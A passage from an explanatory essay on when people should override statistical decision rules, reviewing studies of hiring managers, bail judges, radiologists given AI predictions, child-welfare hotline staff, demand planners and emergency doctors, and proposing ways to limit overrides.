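They then measured how often managers overrode the rule. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. Hiring one yellow applicant over three greens counted as three exceptions. To allow for differences between pools, they divided each total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. The average rate was 22%, in data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires.

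Among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed longer. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened jobs by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

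This comparison is between managers, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also compared workers hired as exceptions with applicants who were passed over but got a job at the same location a month or more later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

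The results for yellow applicants are especially informative because the test distinguished only weakly between yellow and green. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed just 12 days longer than yellows on average. A modest piece of good evidence would therefore have justified choosing a particular yellow applicant over a green one, without anything as decisive as a broken leg. The managers' choices still did no better than the test's ranking.

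Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had declined. They repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. Managers might also have made exceptions for applicants they expected to leave sooner but work better. The data included the number of tasks completed per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, and those hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

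Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly choose which managers could make exceptions, so unmeasured differences between the managers' applicants could explain part of the result. They also warn against applying the result to every job. The workers in the study performed one simple task alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own information to be more useful in skilled jobs with complicated tasks, where an applicant's strengths are harder to measure with a questionnaire.

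## When people know something the rule does not

Bail judges and radiologists do the kind of skilled work where Hoffman and colleagues expected a person's own knowledge to be more useful. Both have information that the rule lacks, although it is often in a file that any colleague could open. They therefore have a better reason to override the rule than people who only weigh the recorded facts differently.

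If people with private information still do worse than the rule, either the information is worthless or they are using it badly. A court or hospital needs to know which, because training might help only with the second problem. Hit rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers have done so by giving people the extra information in only some cases, or by comparing people's decisions with a model of how they usually decide.

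### Judges who overrode a bail score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided 37,855 bail cases between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the trial. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested again. Bail is therefore a clearer test than probation, where officers may have other aims.

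The judge first reads a report on the defendant. It gives two risk scores from 1 to 6, based on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. It also contains facts that are not used in the scores, including the details of the charge, whether the defendant has a home and a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges generally make up their minds from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

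It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and the rule would also release 80, but not the same 80. Researchers can see what happened to everyone the judge released, but not what the defendants he jailed would have done if the rule had released them. Leaving those defendants out would bias the comparison. If the judge is good at recognising dangerous defendants, the ones left out will be the most dangerous of those the rule would release, and the rule will look better than it is.

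Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the way cases reach judges. Judges work rotating shifts, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is nearly random, and each judge faces much the same mix of people. Among defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff, one judge may release 80%, another 90% and another nearly all. If a judge releases everyone in this group, researchers can observe the group's true misconduct rate, which also holds for the similar defendants who went before stricter judges.

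Where no judge releases quite everyone, the researchers plot defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate, fit a line and extend it to 100%. This gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the rule would release. Repeating the calculation with other cutoffs shows how much misconduct the rule would have allowed at any release rate in the judges' range.

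The researchers could then compare each judge with the rule at that judge's own release rate. A judge who wants fewer people in jail might override many recommendations while agreeing with every forecast. If this judge released the 90% of defendants with the lowest scores, the misconduct rate would match the rule's at that release rate. The rates can differ only if the judge chose different people, so the comparison measures forecasting skill separately from leniency.

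On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the rule. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that share is wide.

The judges in the study released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. This is a rough estimate, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points, but it gives no sign that the judges were jailing the riskiest people.

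The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the rule. The estimate allows for the chance that some judges would beat the rule by luck, and performance was fairly stable. When the misconduct rate predicted from the first half of a judge's cases was one point higher relative to the rule's, the rate in the second half was about 0.7 points higher relative to the rule's on average.

### What the better judges noticed

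To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a weaker group, who were very likely to be worse than the rule, and a stronger group of everyone else. The split is crude because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise. At the same release rates, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the rule for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the stronger group.

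The two groups overrode the rule about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the risk score. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests they made good use of something outside the recorded facts.

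The weaker judges had the same reports as the stronger judges but drew the wrong conclusions. They were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning on file, although both facts did predict misconduct.

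They also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. In the four shifts after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges hardly changed theirs. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, so the event was not feedback on the judge's own decisions. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The extra detentions fell mainly on people with low risk scores, and misconduct did not noticeably decline. Another defendant's recent violent crime is not a fact about the case being decided, though it may feel like special knowledge that the rule lacks.

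The researchers also asked judges what they considered when setting money bail. Among the 28 who answered, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race. The survey was small and recorded only what judges believed about their own decisions. Adding the other facts in the reports to the researchers' model still explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage, so nobody has identified exactly what these judges knew.

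Some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from forecasting. They were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the stronger judges partly changed the outcomes that the study uses to measure their forecasts. Comparing judges at equal release rates does not remove this effect, because two judges can release the same people under different conditions.

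### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In an experiment, researchers can decide who receives private information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether to add an AI program's predictions and whether to add the patient's history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The four conditions were the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, and with both.

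The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so it did not have the patient's history. That history can help clarify an ambiguous image. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray, for example, may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia the likely explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or further tests. The researchers compared these probabilities with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful private information and used at least some of it. Part of this gain may come from the comparison itself, because the five specialists had read the same histories.

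Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the scale.

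Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. They measured both errors using cases in which the same radiologist had assessed the same patient with and without the AI. One error was giving the AI's prediction too little weight. A correct update would multiply the radiologist's odds by the likelihood ratio of the prediction, but they estimate that a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. If this were the only error, the AI would still have helped, because radiologists would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

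The other error is double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen in the same X-ray, which can move a radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction.

Some invented figures show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the condition, and the AI then gives 30%. Considered alone, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence, with the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, raises the estimate to about 59%. But suppose the AI usually gives about 60% when a radiologist sees a shadow like this one. Then 30% is evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should lower the estimate below 50%.

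In 21.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way by itself and the other way in light of the radiologist's own reading. The predictions made the radiologists less accurate in these cases.

The history was useful. Correctly combining the AI's predictions with the judgments of radiologists who had seen the history would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. Because the radiologists combined the evidence so badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

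A patient's history is not much like a broken leg, because every patient has a history, its effect is usually moderate, and the meaning of a cough depends on what the X-ray shows. The AI lacks this information mainly because someone has to remove identifying details from medical notes by hand before a developer can use them. If hospitals solve that problem, developers can add the history to the AI's inputs, and this reason for departing from its predictions will mostly disappear.

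### The same weight every time

People who combine their own forecast with a rule's should stay close to the rule and move far from it only when they know something important. But in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants who combined an algorithm's demand forecasts with their own tended to give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information.

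Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, a shop manager predicts 140, and the manager always averages the two, giving a final forecast of 120. If the manager has no special knowledge and 100 is the best estimate, the adjustment adds an error of 20 units. If the manager knows that a rival shop has just closed, and this justifies the whole increase to 140, the final forecast is 20 units too low. The manager adjusts too much in the first case and too little in the second, but someone who looked only at the average adjustment might think it was a sensible balance.

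This habit helps explain why the gains from private information are so often disappointing. The rule should get almost no weight when someone knows a fact as decisive as a broken leg, and almost all the weight in most other cases, so no constant weight suits both.

In another of the paper's experiments, participants' error fell by 25% when they could see which facts the algorithm used, though not how it combined them. This makes sense because people can't tell which of their facts the rule lacks unless they know which ones it already includes. But knowing the inputs is not always enough. Federal probation officers cited drug use as a reason to override even though they had scored the risk factors themselves, including drug use.

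### A fault in a child-welfare score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the computer marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

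The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores for some families. The error let researchers observe experts making serious decisions with a faulty rule, which no experiment could ethically arrange. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

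Staff investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. They were even better at noticing underestimated risk. When the computer showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, so a measure other than the corrected score also justified the staff's suspicions. Staff found overestimated risk harder to catch, and outside the highest range of scores they treated those cases much like correctly scored ones.

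The staff could do this because they had information the score lacked. They heard the call, and they could open the same government records, which still contained the correct entries. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who have the score from the start would develop the same skill.

The result does not prove that staff recognised particular scores as wrong, because someone who read the records carefully and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But staff as a group clearly paid some attention to the score, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced it. They seem to have used the score without relying on it completely.

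A mistaken entry is like a broken leg in most respects, but even easier to deal with. If a family has had three earlier investigations and the computer has counted none, anyone can check the record and see that the score is unreliable, without needing a theory of family life. Meehl's observer had to estimate how a broken leg changes the chance of a cinema visit, whereas someone who finds a wrong entry can correct it and run the rule again. The new score also accounts for any interaction between the corrected entry and the family's other facts.

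People do not always correct such errors impartially. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges, who sometimes received incorrect sentencing recommendations because of human error. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### Which changes to sales forecasts helped

Businesses routinely override statistical sales forecasts, and they can soon check those overrides against actual sales. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual arrangement in supply-chain companies. A simple program forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, and planners then adjust the forecast for exceptional circumstances they have heard about. The program lacks much relevant information, so planners are much more likely to improve on it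 than a judge is to improve on a score built from criminal records.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments to the statistical forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to bring the greatest improvements, while small ones often made forecasts worse. A likely reason is that planners seldom make a large change without definite news, such as the loss of a major customer, but can make a small one on a hunch.

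Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and planners more often made them when they should have lowered the forecast or left it alone. In the 2006 study, planners also used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism.

The kind of news may matter as well. When a customer cancels an order, the planner can subtract the lost sale from the forecast, because the cancellation affects the outcome directly, as a broken leg does. The effect of a promotion depends on the price, the season and what competitors do, so the planner has to guess how many shoppers will respond. If bad news in these companies tended to be more like a cancelled order, planners would have used it better than good news even without any optimism. The direction of an adjustment is therefore a weak guide to its quality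 unless the reason for it is also known.

### Chess, where the program sees everything

A chess player who overrules the computer has no information about the position that the computer lacks, and no hidden fact can make a good move bad. The player is relying only on their own evaluation of the same facts, which is weaker than that of the best programs. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, those programs had reached a rating of about 3300, while the highest rating any human had achieved was 2882, by the world champion Magnus Carlsen in 2014. On the standard rating scale, a gap that large means the human can expect about 8 points from 100 games.

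Even so, teams of humans and computers were for some years stronger than computers alone in tournaments that let players consult several programs. People must therefore sometimes have evaluated positions better than the programs did, or known which program to trust. Two American amateurs won the first such tournament, in 2005. The most successful players overruled the computer only a handful of times in a game, whereas some grandmasters did badly because they interfered too often. The teams' advantage shrank as the programs improved.

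If a person beats a program only by evaluating the same facts better, that advantage will disappear once the program evaluates them well enough. An advantage from private information lasts longer, because even a better program cannot use a fact it never receives. A chess player might know that the opponent has a fever. The fever doesn't change which move is objectively best, but knowing about it could improve a forecast of the winner based only on the players' ratings.

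### Where the real broken legs have gone

The bail report in the study gives the example of a defendant who is homeless, is charged with endangering the welfare of children, and is already on release for similar charges. The pretrial officer also sees signs of mental illness. The risk scores ignore these striking facts, which may well matter, but none of them is comparable to a hip cast. Many defendants share each of them, their effects on behaviour are uncertain, and they overlap with one another and with the criminal record that the scores already use. At the average misconduct rate of 14.7%, a fact would make misconduct the better forecast only if it were almost six times as common among defendants who commit misconduct as among those who don't.

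The court did have a fact that resembled a hip cast. Some defendants were subject to a detainer, a hold that prevented the judge from releasing them whatever their risk score. A person who stays in jail will not commit a new crime in the city, just as a person in a hip cast will not go to the cinema. Angelova and colleagues found 2,144 such cases, about one in 20, and removed them from the study because the judge had no decision to make. At the child-welfare hotline, the law required an investigation whenever a call concerned bodily injury or sexual abuse, and De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise left out those calls, which made up 19% of the total.

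Neither fact is rare, which is probably why both places had already made it a stop item. Studies of discretion then measure how people handle the remaining cases, where the special facts are weaker or harder to interpret. People could therefore do poorly in such studies and still have excellent judgment about the plainest exceptions. Poor results also give a judge or caseworker reason to doubt that a familiar special fact is as decisive as it seems, because if it really settled such cases, the office would probably already have a rule for it.

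## Ways to decide in advance when an override is allowed

Most experts who override a rule already believe that they do so only for good reasons, so telling them to wait for a broken-leg case may change little. To turn the advice into a policy, an office has to settle who decides whether a fact qualifies and what evidence they need. It can then test the policy as it would test a rule. Whenever an expert wants to depart from the rule, staff record both forecasts and whether the policy allowed the override, then add the outcome later. The office can then compare the hit rates of the rule alone, the rule with every override the experts wanted, and the rule with only the overrides the policy allowed. Staff need to record refused overrides too, because otherwise the office can't tell whether the policy blocked mistakes or good calls.

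### Letting past results set the required confidence

In 1957 Meehl proposed using the expert's confidence to decide when to allow an override. The expert states how sure they are each time they disagree with the formula. Once the outcomes are known, the clinic allows overrides only at confidence levels at which the expert has usually been right.

Suppose a clinician has disagreed with a yes-or-no formula about 100 patients. The last column of this invented record gives the range of long-run success rates that fit each result reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval).

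| Stated confidence | Overrides | Clinician right | Share right | Plausible long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure | 55 | 22 | 40% | 28–53% |
| Sure | 30 | 15 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Almost certain | 15 | 12 | 80% | 55–93% |

Overall, the clinician was right 49 times and the formula 51 times, so allowing every override led to two fewer correct forecasts. If the clinic had allowed only the "almost certain" overrides, it would have gained 12 correct forecasts and lost 3. It is unclear whether to allow overrides in the middle band, because the true share of correct overrides there could be well above or below one half.

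The result for the top band is encouraging but could still be luck. Someone tossing a coin would be right at least 12 times out of 15 about 1.8% of the time. The clinic also picked the best of three bands after seeing the results, which raises the chance that some band would look this good by luck to as much as 5%. The clinic should check the top band on new cases. If the clinician is right in about 10 of the next 15, the combined figure is 22 out of 30, or 73%, with a plausible range of 56–86%. This is lower than the original 80%, but the case for allowing these overrides is stronger because the new cases played no part in choosing the band.

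Meehl's method works even if the clinician is badly overconfident, as long as they are right more often when they are more confident. For example, a clinician who is right 73% of the time when "almost certain" is overconfident, but should still override a yes-or-no forecast at that level of confidence if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

The method is slow, however. A clinician who is almost certain three times a year needs five years to collect 15 cases. Also, once an override requires the clinician to report being "almost certain", one who badly wants an override may start to use the phrase for weaker hunches. The clinic therefore has to keep scoring the judgments in the top band and withdraw the permission if the results get worse.

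### A named fact and a second person's approval

An office that cannot wait years for a record can instead require the expert to name a specific fact and say where a colleague can check it. The colleague then approves or refuses the override. This suits Meehl's example well, since anyone can see the professor's cast.

The federal probation system already had rules limiting overrides. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* explains that national policy told officers overrides should be relatively rare and were for cases where the tool had misjudged someone's risk. Officers had to write a comprehensive justification for a discretionary override, and a supervisor had to approve every override. Officers still changed about one risk level in ten, and Cohen and colleagues found that the changes made the levels less accurate.

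The policy required officers to give reasons, but they evidently still cited facts the tool had already counted, such as drug use, or reasons that had more to do with workload than risk. A supervisor is also a weak check if they share the officer's wish to be cautious and read only the officer's account.

These approvals added to the probation office's workload. The office had an average of 3.1 contacts a month with or about each low-risk person whom officers moved to the highest level, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people.

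A stricter form could reject many such requests without much judgment. The officer would first state whether the fact, or something closely related to it, is among the rule's inputs. The officer would then imagine ten people with this fact and the same score, and estimate how many would turn out as the rule forecasts. An answer of "four" indicates a weak exception that a small error would erase, while for a hip cast the answer is "none". The colleague should answer the second question before seeing the officer's figure, so that the approval rests on an independent estimate.

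A strict requirement to name a decisive fact would probably have blocked many good overrides by the bail judges who did better than the risk score, because they were using something that researchers could not identify even with the judges' reports. It would also have blocked many of the other judges' bad overrides. Since about 90% of the judges did worse than the score, the court's decisions would probably have improved overall. Decisions might get worse under the same requirement in an office with a proven group of skilled experts.

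### Adding the observation to the rule

Dawes and colleagues would rather change the rule than allow exceptions to it. Once an expert's observation is added to the rule as a variable, its value can be "discovered rather than simply hypothesized".

A parole office could add interviewers' judgment to its formula by asking them to rate every prisoner on a quality such as readiness for release, including prisoners about whom they have no strong feeling. If they rated only the striking cases, the statistician would have no other prisoners to compare them with. The statistician then refits the formula with the rating included and tests it on new cases. Refitting also deals with double counting, because ratings that only repeat what the criminal record indicates get a weight near zero. Nobody has to estimate the overlap by intuition.

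This works only for facts common enough to tabulate. A clinic with 500 new patients a year would need about 40 years to collect 20 examples of a fact that occurs in one patient in 1,000.

A partial solution is to combine rare facts that have the same effect. The sociologist could record "physically unable to leave home tonight" instead of recording broken legs, surgery and arrests separately. If such obstacles together affect one person in 100, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 cases. But someone still has to decide what belongs in the category, and if observers include bad colds, the variable will become a weaker predictor.

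Dawes and colleagues see little reason to endorse a judgment about one person that is unconnected to judgments about anyone else. They note that even experts who claim to use pure intuition defend it by citing experience with similar people. This is a strong objection to a bare hunch, but it has less force against a broken-leg override, which rests on wide experience of immobilised people.

### Limits on the rule's output

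An office can also leave individual cases alone and set bounds on what the rule may recommend. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, use the example of a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and has set a cap of $5.00, so the station charges $5.00. If the software had recommended $4.90, the manager would have followed it. In symbols, the final decision is the smaller of the algorithm's figure and the cap:

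final decision = min(algorithm's figure, cap)

The cap changes the price only when the algorithm's figure is above it. If the cap is never below the best possible price, it can only help, because it lowers only prices that are too high. But if the manager sets the cap very high to be safe, it will rarely apply, while a low cap will sometimes replace a correct price with a worse one. The ideal cap equals the best price, which the manager doesn't know.

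Chen and colleagues prove that such limits usually stop being useful as data accumulate. Suppose a program forecasts weekly sales by averaging past weeks, and sales typically vary by 20 units around their true average. With 25 weeks of data, the program's typical error is 4 units, and a manager's cap is sure to help if it is never more than about 2.8 units too low. With 2,500 weeks of data, the typical error falls to 0.4 units and the margin for the cap shrinks to about 0.3 units, and few managers know their sales that precisely.

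The proof assumes that more data bring the program closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which that assumption fails: the program lacks an important fact, it assumes the wrong kind of relationship between price and demand, or its data contain errors.

A missing fact can cause an error that more data won't fix. In an invented example, a car wash sells 100 − 10 × (its own price) + 5 × (its rival's price) washes a day. In the past, the two businesses always charged the same price. A program without data on the rival therefore estimates that each extra dollar reduces sales by 5 washes a day, when the reduction is 10 if the rival's price stays the same. It recommends a price of $10, however many days of data it has. If the rival is now charging $6.67, a price of $10 brings in about $333 a day, while matching the rival brings in about $444. The owner could gain that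 $111 without knowing the formula, by following a policy of never charging more than the rival.

Chen and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in which merchants could modify the orders of an automated stock-planning system. Their changes reduced profit overall but increased it for growing products that had little sales history. This fits the theory, since the system had the least data on those products.

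A limit works best when the output is absurd. It does little when the case is unusual but the output is ordinary, such as a 0.90 chance that someone will go to the cinema. To catch a broken leg, the limit would have to depend on a new fact about the case, as the car wash owner's does, and someone would have to choose that fact in advance and look it up every time.

### Testing whether experts add anything

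Before giving experts the power to override a rule, an office could test whether they know anything relevant that the rule leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) developed such a test in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard rule, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates these patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure and liver disease. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 are considered safe to send home.

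Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or be sent home and have to return within 30 days. The doctors were right about only 55% of patients. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% and caught 98% of those who had one of these outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. The doctors might still have known something useful, because their accuracy depended on their caution as well as their knowledge. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it.

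The ideal test compares patients who are identical on all nine facts, since any formula that uses only those facts gives them the same score. But matching the 2,893 patients set aside for building the test in this way produced 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Grouping patients by their total score gives larger groups, but a better formula based on the same nine facts might give different scores to patients in the same group.

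Alur and colleagues found a compromise between the two:

1. They chose a family of possible rules, in this case every decision tree that asks up to three questions in a row about the nine facts or the score.
2. A computer divided the patients into groups within which none of these rules should be much use for forecasting the outcome. There were seven groups.
3. Within each group, they checked whether the patients whom doctors admitted did worse than those whom doctors sent home, using 724 patients who had played no part in forming the groups.

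They measured the relation in step 3 with a correlation coefficient, and used a related measure, covariance, to work out how much the doctors' decisions could improve forecasts. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients in a group do badly, and the doctors admit 50 patients, including 30 of those 40. If admission were unrelated to the outcome, 20% of the group (0.40 × 0.50) would be both admitted and do badly. The actual figure is 30%, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10. Alur and colleagues prove that using the doctors' decisions within a group lowers the average squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here that is 4 × 0.10², or 0.04. Forecasting 0.40 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24, while forecasting 0.60 for admitted patients and 0.20 for the others gives 0.20.

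In the real data, the doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within the groups, most clearly in the fourth of the seven, so the doctors seem to have noticed something that no rule in the family could capture. A more complicated rule might have captured it from the same nine facts, so this is weaker evidence that the doctors had private information than a comparison of identical patients would be. Using the doctors' decisions in every group lowered the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be chance with 724 patients.

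The test works well for showing whether a group of experts has anything to contribute, and in which kinds of case. It cannot identify a broken-leg case, because a fact that affects one patient in 1,000 would hardly change the correlation in any group.

### Assigning each case to the person or the rule

Once an office knows in which cases its experts add useful information, it can give them those cases and leave the rest to the rule. In the bleeding study, each of the seven groups could have one of three policies (admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the doctor decide), which makes 2,187 combinations. One combination left only the fourth group to the doctors and decided 86% of cases automatically. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who did badly and needlessly admitted 53.6% of the others, while the doctors admitted 99.7% and 77.0%, respectively.

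If 420 of 1,000 patients do badly, this policy would avoid about 136 needless admissions and miss about 10 more patients who needed care. Guidelines recommend catching at least 99% of patients who need care, so Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use. Its figures may also overstate how well it works, because they come from the same 724 patients used to compare all 2,187 combinations.

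An expert with useful knowledge may still make worse decisions than the rule if their goals differ from the office's. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows mathematically that handing a case to the expert is worthwhile only if the office would make the same decision after seeing what the expert sees.

Suppose a child-protection agency wants to investigate any family with more than a 30% chance of serious harm. The caseworker, who has to make the visits, investigates only above 50%. The score gives a family a 35% chance. If the phone call will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%, the agency should leave the case to the caseworker, because they would make the same decision at either figure. If the call can move the figure only to 45% or 25%, the caseworker will never investigate, so the agency would do better to ignore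 the call and investigate every such family. In Xu's model, a policy that always requires a human decision can therefore be worse than having no human involved. The model assumes that the caseworker interprets the call correctly, which is optimistic given that the radiologists double-counted the AI's evidence.

Many governments require a person to oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies assume a skill most people lack, since people often reject good recommendations and follow bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often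 as they were. Ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline caught many errors, so the skill exists in some places. Evidence about people who can override freely also doesn't settle how well they would do under a narrow policy. But Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Green's proposal is a reasonable response to such results. It would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm.

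Guo and Spiess suggest giving people a few facts chosen for each case instead of a recommendation. They simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes and a reader who has to infer the characteristics not shown. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. This might help an expert spend less time on routine details, but the algorithm can only choose from facts already in the file.

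Assigning cases by score may leave nobody to notice a broken leg. The natural cases to automate are those where the rule's prediction is most certain, because ordinary private information is least likely to change the decision. But a broken leg matters most when such a prediction is wrong. A hospital that automatically sends low-scoring patients home could still let any nurse stop a discharge by naming a fact that a colleague can confirm at the bedside. A doctor can review every stopped discharge if nurses stop one in 500, but a rate of one in five would mean that they are also stopping discharges for reasons other than broken legs.

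## A changed trend compared with an exceptional case

Suppose the nurses at that hospital stopped one discharge in 500 for years and now stop one in 50. They may have become less strict about what counts as a broken leg. But the score may also be out of date, for example because a new infection makes low-scoring patients sicker than they used to be. In that case the score will underestimate the risk for everyone it rates as low-risk until someone refits it, so the patients the nurses hold back are not exceptions.

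Statisticians call a changed trend a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the relation that a rule describes. It makes the rule itself wrong from some date on, unlike a broken leg, which leaves the rule right about everyone else.

### The cinema example as a structural break

On the Friday when Professor X is in a hip cast, the equation still works for other people. Of 100 others with a forecast of 0.90, about 90 will go to the cinema. The equation will also work for the professor again once his leg heals. The observer should change the professor's forecast for a few weeks and leave the equation unchanged.

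Now suppose nobody has a broken leg, but the town's only cinema has doubled its prices, and people with a forecast of 0.90 now go only 60% of the time. If the equation were still right, there would be practically no chance that 60 or fewer out of 100 such people would go, so one Friday's count would be enough to detect the change. An observer who asked the 40 people at home for their reasons would hear about colds and visits from relatives, and might record 40 separate exceptions without noticing the price increase.

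Telling a changed trend from an exceptional case usually requires looking at other cases. Suppose the observer follows only Professor X, who has gone to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten for years and now stays at home three weeks running. If nothing had changed and the Fridays were independent, the chance of this would be one in 1,000. Something has probably changed, but the professor's record looks the same whether he broke his leg or the cinema raised its prices. To tell which, the observer would have to find out whether the neighbours have stopped going too.

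### One series and no file of similar cases

A trend model is a statistical rule that forecasts a quantity by continuing the curve fitted to its past values. It uses only that one series, with no similar cases for comparison, so someone who extends a trend is usually in the same position as the observer who follows only one professor.

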